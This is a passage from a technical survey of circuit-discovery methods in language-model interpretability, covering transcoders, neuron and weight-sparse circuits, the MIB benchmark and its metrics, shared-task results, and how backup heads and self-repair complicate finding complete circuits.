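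On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a lower replacement score (0.37).

The next table shows the effect of the pruning cutoff for a prompt where the model completes the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group". Pruned nodes count as errors in the table.

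| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls gradually, so it gives no clear basis for calling any one of these graphs minimal. The scores also don't show that the model could complete the acronym with only those 55 nodes intact, because computing them involves no ablation. In separate experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on later features and the measured effect was 0.72. In a broader test, the local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

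Freezing attention leaves out another part of the mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to.

The size of a graph also depends on the type and number of features. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which may be how the original model works. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote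 twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They group similar features by hand, so the number of boxes in a published diagram depends partly on their judgment.

### Neurons reconsidered

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from Transluce and Stanford, challenges the assumption that neuron circuits have to be large. An MLP layer computes thousands of nonlinear activations, then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues, treated the entries of output vectors as "neurons". A single nonzero activation changes nearly every entry of that vector, so a mechanism that uses few activations can look as if it involves many neurons.

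The researchers repeated the subject-verb task on Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top k and mean-ablated the other units of the same type. The score was the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms.

Using the activations instead of the outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which modifies the backward-pass rules, closed this gap for the MLP layers. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behavior. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

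Neurons also outperformed MLP outputs with zero ablation and when the search used no counterfactual sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons again performed about as well as SAE features, and the number of features in the SAE made little difference.

These 200 neurons are sufficient only while the attention heads work normally, just as the 26 IOI heads need the MLP layers. The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but it would be about 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum.

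Ameisen and colleagues had concluded instead that transcoders clearly outperform neurons. But they selected neurons by activity rather than by estimated effect on the output. According to the neuron paper, they also never ran their own tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features, which would be the fairest comparison. Neurons also need no extra training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 H100 GPU-hours to train.

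Circuits of equal size may still differ in how easy they are to understand. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated features as much more interpretable than neurons, though they saw neurons of the unfavorable kind. The neuron paper provides some evidence that neurons can be interpretable too, from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Its method found 257 important neurons for this question, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the ones Anthropic had found with transcoders in another model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

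The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates grouping and describing the neurons.

### Training a model to have small circuits

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* changes the model instead of the units. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

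The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask over the nodes with a penalty on circuit size. As in DiscoGP, each gate in the mask is fully open or closed on every forward pass, but here removed nodes take their average value over the training text. The researchers then searched for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

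They tuned the settings over 256 runs for each model and task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar loss on the training text. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and nine edges, each a single weight. One neuron in it detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value.

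A circuit this detailed can yield specific predictions. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a bracket signal over all previous tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

The researchers preferred averages to patching because patching would miss the components that copy a variable name shared by both prompts in a pair. They also argue that moving a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than it helps. The replication study in the previous section is evidence against this, at least for zero ablation, since it used masks and found circuits for a nonsense task. The researchers' own search did not produce strictly minimal circuits, because it left some irrelevant nodes that they removed by hand.

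For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser reduces its capability. Larger models improve the trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of comparable ability, so the researchers consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

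*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the single weight as its unit and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanation, far more than in dense models. Scale is still the main obstacle. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult in November 2026.

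## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most results so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, each with its own prompts, ablations and circuit sizes. A shared benchmark has to standardize all three, and circuit size is the hardest to standardize fairly. The invented scores below show the faithfulness of circuits of four sizes, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score.

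| Share of edges kept | Method A | Method B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Comparing the methods at 1% would favor A and comparing them at 10% would favor B, but neither comparison would show that B overshoots the full model at 50%.

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, therefore scores the whole curve. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the graph, and f is its faithfulness, the two measures are

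CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. In practice, MIB measures f at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines. For method A, the three segments give

CPR = 0.09 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.95

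CMD = 0.09 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.04.

Method B, with a CPR of 1.22 and a CMD of 0.31, does better than Method A on CPR but worse on CMD. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on it.

The random order gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.74. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that any ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. That range contains half of the total area, while circuits with up to 1% of the edges, the ones people might hope to understand, account for only a hundredth of the total.

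### What MIB tests

MIB uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. Mueller and colleagues kept only the 12 model-task pairs where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

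Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual version that supplies the values for ablated components. Researchers can search on a training set and tune their methods on a validation set. One test set is public and another is private, so nobody can tune a method on the private prompts. For IOI, the private prompts also use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

Some methods select edges, others whole nodes or single numbers within a node's output. To compare their sizes, MIB uses a *weighted edge count*:

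|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|,

summed over the circuit's edges from any component u to any component v. Here N_u is the set of numbers that u outputs, and N_C is the set of numbers that the circuit keeps. If a circuit keeps 192 of a component's 768 output numbers, each edge out of that component counts as a quarter of an edge. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

None of the trained language models has a known correct circuit, so MIB adds a small model from InterpBench with a circuit planted in it. InterpBench models get their weights from gradient descent, whereas Tracr compiles weights that look little like those of a trained network. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs. Swapping a component of the planted circuit must change the output as it would in the program the circuit implements, and swapping any other component must leave the output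 unchanged. MIB scores a method by the probability that it ranks a random edge of the planted circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

### Results for the standard methods

Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution and mask training outperform other approaches. For mask training, they used uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson developed alongside optimal ablation. One of the approaches that did worse was information flow routes, which rates an edge by how closely its contribution resembles the sum it feeds into, without patching anything.

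The next table averages the scores for MIB's attribution methods listed in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The paper merges addition and subtraction, which leaves 11 combinations. The ablation in parentheses was used in the search, while every test used counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
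| EAP (mean) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs (counterfactual) | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations (counterfactual) | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, which Hanna and colleagues proposed, had the best averages. It beat plain EAP by a wide margin on CPR but barely on CMD, where lower is better. On the challenge science questions, plain EAP had the better CMD, 0.18 compared with 0.22. Using the same ablation in the search as in the test mattered more than the choice of gradient. EAP's CMD more than doubled when the search used mean ablation instead.

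Part of this ranking reverses on the planted circuit. EAP-IG with blended inputs did worst of the four attribution methods, behind even EAP with mean ablation. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a method that is good at finding edges that preserve an output may be less good at finding the edges of a known mechanism.

Exact activation patching of every edge did not reliably outperform its approximations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had a CPR of 2.30, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. But in Qwen, EAP-IG scored higher on both IOI (1.63 vs. 1.21) and the color questions (1.16 vs. 0.85). Scoring whole nodes with integrated gradients did poorly on most tasks, but on the color questions in Llama it had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG on edges.

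### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their *parallel* ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. They also tried weighted averages, minimums and maximums, but the plain mean worked best. The *sequential* ensemble initializes the gates in Edge Pruning with EAP-IG scores, so mask training starts from a reasonable guess. The *hybrid* ensemble averages the scores from all four methods.

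Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the method for choosing edges. An edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and filled the rest with the edges that had the highest absolute scores. They replaced greedy construction with *integer linear programming*, in which a solver chooses the whole set of edges at once. This finds the best set according to the scores, but that set may not be the most faithful.

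Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

Only three combinations have CPR scores from all three teams:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colors, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
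| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble improved on EAP-IG by 31%, 15% and 3%. On the color questions, however, averaging in plain EAP and the other version of EAP-IG, which scored only 0.85 and 0.77, lowered the score by about a third. Path scoring did well on GPT-2 small but was barely better than a random order on IOI in Qwen.

Nikankin and colleagues covered nine combinations. Their results were better than EAP-IG's on CPR in seven, but on CMD they were better in three, tied in three and worse in three. On the color questions in Llama, their CMD was much worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. They also used different selection rules for the two measures, because edges that work against the correct answer worsen CPR but not necessarily CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and concluded that the best method seems to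 depend on the measure.

The size of these gains is a little uncertain. Arad and colleagues label all scores as results on the private test sets, but their figures for the older methods match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public sets. Part of each gain may therefore come from differences in the test prompts.

### Scores from 2026

The reported gains from several newer gradient methods are modest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP on Llama 3.1, where it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on two, with an average of 0.08. In Arad and colleagues' tables, plain EAP also averages 0.08 on Llama's five tasks and EAP-IG with blended inputs averages 0.10, so there was little room for improvement. Zhang and Wang report that their multi-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings, with IOI in Gemma as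 the main exception. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that scores comparably to EAP and EAP-IG.

Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, took first place on the leaderboard. On the private test sets, its edge circuits had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr is a form of mask training that learns a single ranking of components for all circuit sizes. Each training step draws a random size k, sets soft gates that add up to k, with higher values for higher-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to raise the logit difference.

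An average faithfulness of 5.6 is a very poor match for the full model, which scores 1. MAttr maximizes the logit difference and draws all sizes with equal probability, so its training objective is close to CPR. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) evaluated MAttr's published node circuits and found that most of its lead on CPR came from overshooting. MAttr's values of 1 − CMD added up to only 1.0 over the 12 combinations, an average CMD of about 0.92, which is worse than a random order. Their own method, JuntaLearner, totaled 9.1, an average CMD of 0.24.

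Both teams propose measures that average over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Arora and colleagues' *compactness* uses the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one. When MAttr's training sizes were also drawn on a logarithmic scale, its compactness rose and its CPR fell. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' *circuit recognition score* uses faithfulness, capped at 1 so that overshooting doesn't raise the score. They compare two rankings of heads for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behavior with the smallest circuits, while the second has no effect until about 1% of the heads are included and then overshoots. The second does better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better), but the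 first does better on the circuit recognition score (0.76 to 0.59).

JuntaLearner samples sets of attention heads, patches each set and learns which heads belong to the sets that do the most damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other methods on five tasks in three models. *Kill* is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching all heads. *Net* is *kill* minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages of the circuit recognition score, with heads ranked by signed effect where a method allows more than one ranking.

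| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tuned JuntaLearner on the same five tasks they used to compare the methods, so its lead of 0.01 over exact patching means little. EAP-IG came last in this comparison, although it was the best attribution method on MIB. In Qwen3, the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest tended to be the same across tasks, so removing them for one task also hurt performance on others.

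### What each method costs

Arad and colleagues did not compare how much computation the methods need, which differs far more than their scores do. In the table below, the times for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning come from Bhaskar and colleagues' test with 200 examples on one H100. The two times for Llama come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' slowest task. Times from different studies are only roughly comparable.

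| Method | Passes through the model | Example of run time |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | One forward pass per prompt | – |
| Exact patching of single components | One forward pass per component and prompt | 97 minutes (1,024 heads, Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Greedy removal (ACDC) | At least one forward pass per edge and prompt | 5.2 hours (GPT-2 small) |
| EAP, RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | 21 seconds for EAP (GPT-2 small) |
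| EAP-IG | One forward and one backward pass per step and prompt pair, usually with five steps | About five times as long as EAP |
| Edge Pruning | Forward and backward passes at each of 3,000 steps, repeated for each circuit size | 46 minutes (GPT-2 small) |
| MAttr | One backward pass per example, with 500 examples for nodes and 5,000 for edges | – |
| JuntaLearner | Forward and backward passes for every sampled set, over 30 to 150 steps | 14–16 minutes (1,024 heads, Llama-3.1-8B) |
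| Certified greedy removal | One verifier query per component | 50 minutes (72 filters, image classifier) |

Exact patching needs more compute as the number of components grows, while JuntaLearner does not. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, exact patching took seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower. Arora and colleagues estimate that covering all circuit sizes with ordinary mask training takes about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

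### Whether the scores assume one right circuit

CPR and CMD reward small faithful circuits without assuming that each behavior has a single true circuit. They compare a circuit's output with the full model's output, so two circuits with no edges in common can get the same score. Arad and colleagues describe the aim as finding "a minimal set", and entrants submit either a ranking or nine circuits of different sizes, none of which counts as the single correct answer. Because there are two measures, the best circuit can also depend on the researcher's goal.

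Methods still score higher when they leave out redundant parts. Suppose either of two separate routes is enough for a task, and each contains 2% of the edges. A method that finds one route reaches full faithfulness at 2%, while a method that alternates between adding edges from each route may need 4%. The second method describes the model more completely but scores lower. On MIB's linear scale, this lowers its score by at most about 0.02. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the gap between 2% and 4% covers a tenth of the axis, so the newer measures penalize redundancy more heavily.

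The planted-circuit test assumes that there is one correct circuit. This is reasonable for an InterpBench model, because training suppresses the effects of everything outside the planted circuit. But that training also removes the redundancy that makes the correct circuit uncertain in ordinary models, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a method works when a model can produce the same output in two ways.

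## How backup components mislead the search

When a network can produce the same output in two ways, removing either one may have no visible effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest example. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

Four circuits are possible. In the table, p is the probability that X is 1, and ablation sets a component to 0. The last two columns show what happens when X is 0 but a researcher forces one component to 1, which makes the full model output 1.

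| Circuit | Output on ordinary inputs | Share of errors | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | p | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, {A} and {B} are each as faithful as the full model. Removing A from the full model changes nothing because B still supplies the answer, and vice versa. Ablating one component at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, even though {A, B} is a blocking set.

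Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but doesn't determine whether to select {A} or {B}. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that treats the two components alike gives both circuits the same score. A greedy pass keeps whichever component it happens to test second.

Interventions on single components do distinguish the candidates. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it does not contain A. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches the model every time. The circuit {A} also fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test when K = {A}.

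The stricter test therefore selects the full model, the largest candidate. The test also works only because we know which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant routes may operate on only some inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Backups in trained models

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search with those heads knocked out and selected the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. Before the knockout, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the repeated name.

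They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so the behavior doesn't require dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

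When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 1.0 lowers the logit by only about 0.3. Some of the repair came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues were originally trying to automate ablation with a method similar to ACDC. They point out that ranking components by total effect gives a distorted picture of the intact network, but that some signal remains because the repair is usually incomplete.

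*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, considering only the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though again imperfect.

### A switch or a counterweight

Some of the repair comes from components that were already active before the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI to two heads that lower the logits of names. These heads respond to what the name movers write, so when the name movers are removed, they pay less attention to the name and suppress it less. The backup heads instead pay more attention to the name and raise its logit.

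Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values, using a scale λ on which +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. For most components, the result was close to a straight line:

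contribution = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the original signal weakens, and it is called a *counterweight*. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. The component then contributes 0 normally, 1 at the midpoint and 2 when the signal is reversed. An ordinary ablation would make the component appear to have switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

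This is good evidence that many components respond gradually, but it does not rule out abrupt switches. The lines are averages over hundreds of prompts, so a component that switched on abruptly at a different point on each prompt could also produce a fairly smooth line. Ahmad and colleagues also note that their main experiment covers only one task and one answer token.

Other results also suggest a gradual response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup response grew, while suppression faded almost to zero. But the backup heads did not respond the same way when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, so losing that direct input is not enough to explain the backup response.

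### Removing parts and restoring parts

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes redundancy in terms of three types of gate, which differ in how a component depends on its inputs:

- An **AND gate** works only if all of its inputs are intact.
- An **OR gate** works if at least one input is intact.
- An **ADDER gate** adds up separate contributions from its inputs.

Researchers can search for these inputs in two directions. *Noising* starts with the clean run and replaces parts with corrupted values, as ACDC and most other methods do. *Denoising* starts with the corrupted run and restores clean values. Researchers built a tiny transformer to compare the two. Its heads A₁ and A₂ each output 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 for the ADDER gate. The gate receives their sum, x. Ablating a head sets its contribution to zero.

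| Gate | Formula | Both intact | Remove A₁ or A₂ | Both ablated | Restore A₁ or A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 or 0 | 0 | 0 or 0 |
| OR | min(1, x) | 1 | 1 or 1 | 0 | 1 or 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

In the AND gate, removing either head lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring one head has no effect while the other is still ablated, so denoising one head at a time finds neither.

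The OR gate is the reverse. Removing one head leaves the output at 1, but restoring either head raises it from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both heads while noising misses them. In the ADDER gate, removing or restoring either head changes the output.

ACDC does slightly better on the OR gate because it keeps its earlier deletions in place, so it retains whichever head it tests last. In the tiny transformer, Edge Pruning also kept one of the two heads, and which one depended on how the mask was initialized. Edge attribution patching found neither, because the gradient is zero when both heads are intact.

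The smallest faithful circuit therefore includes all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal disables every gate, as the paper's narrower version of completeness requires, includes all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

The second rule treats each gate in isolation. In the paper's diagram, an AND gate and an OR gate both feed into an ADDER gate that determines the output. Removing the two edges into the ADDER gate would destroy the output, even if the four earlier edges stayed in place. A circuit can therefore pass this completeness test without including any of the inputs to the OR gate.

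### Searching in both directions

The paper addresses this by combining the two directions. For ACDC, it adds the rise in KL divergence from noising an edge to the rise from denoising it, and deletes the edge only if the total is below the threshold. For edge attribution patching, it adds gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. For Edge Pruning, an earlier version of the paper trains a separate mask for each direction and averages the two, because training on both goals at once can produce conflicting gradients.

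Comparing the two searches also classifies the edges. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. For this to work, the two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, it will contain ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be misclassified as AND edges.

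The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small with IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, which otherwise misses OR gates entirely. Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful for edge attribution patching. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

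Combined circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI with 1,000 edges, the number of edges that differed between two runs fell by an average of 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. This supports the view that arbitrary choices between OR edges cause some of the variation. The paper's main results give only the reduction, so it is unclear how much variation remained.

In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class. For instance, several induction heads, which detect repeated sequences, fed into one S-inhibition head. AND gates tended to join heads with different roles. The proportions of the gates depended on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains.

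Some gates do not fit the scheme. With an XOR gate, removing a single input and restoring a single input both change the output, so its edges would look like ADDER edges. Neither test would detect a gate that needs any two of three inputs, because removing one input leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one is not enough.

### Backups that restoring cannot find

Denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate because both are active in the clean run, but it misses a backup that is dormant in that run. Niels and Iván give an example in which B₁ performs a task and inhibits B₂, which takes over only when B₁ is ablated. Because B₂ is inactive in the clean run, neither removing it from that run nor copying its clean output into the corrupted run has any effect.

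Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based on a component's activation, gradient or ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing, because all three can be the same for both.

Their method, CoAx, requires the researcher to name a primary set S, such as the three name mover heads. It then scores every other component u by

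effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u with S intact.

In the A-OR-B model with S = {B}, ablating A causes no errors while B is intact. Once B is gone, ablating A makes the output wrong whenever X is 1, so A gets a positive score. Subtracting the second term filters out components that matter equally in both cases.

On IOI, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx's figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

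Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding CoAx's eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Adding the same eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads did not help. The score covers only the removal of the name movers, so a low score is much easier to achieve than meeting Wang and colleagues' full criterion.

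The evidence is weaker outside IOI name movers. Across 12 other tests, CoAx scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank agreement was only about 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. In eight other models, adding the heads CoAx selected improved circuits for continuing repeated sequences more than adding random heads did. In three of the eight, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well as adding CoAx's selections.

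### Whether a circuit should include backups

Completeness requires a circuit to include its backup components. Niels and Iván describe this requirement as a design decision that people could argue for or against. For IOI, it adds eight heads to a circuit that would otherwise have 18.

The case for including backup components is strongest when someone plans to change the model. By Gong and colleagues' figures, ablating the three name movers to disable IOI would reduce the logit difference by only 11%. A researcher relying on a circuit without backups would expect a much larger effect. Knowing which parts are redundant can also show what is safe to remove. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives the example of an edge that one task uses but that must be removed for another. If the edge is one of several inputs to an OR gate in the first task, removing it need not harm either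 task.

One argument against including backup heads in a circuit is that nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect puzzling for this reason, since it protects against damage the model never normally encounters. They speculate that it might help during training. If the question is how GPT-2 small completes ordinary sentences, a head that contributes nothing to those completions is not part of the explanation, and including it makes the circuit harder to understand.

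It is also unclear when to stop looking for backups. Removing the name movers reveals one group, and removing that group might reveal another. Wang and colleagues' greedy test still found large gaps between their circuit and the model when the circuit included all eight backup heads. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, freezing the eight heads that CoAx selected weakened the behavior by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups. The published list therefore probably leaves out some components that help repair the behavior.

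How much a redundant component matters depends largely on whether it is active on ordinary inputs. In the A-OR-B model, A and B both carry the answer every time, so a circuit containing only A leaves out part of what the model does. A fully dormant backup matters only for questions about a damaged model. The IOI backups fall in between, because they already contribute to the answer while the name movers are intact.

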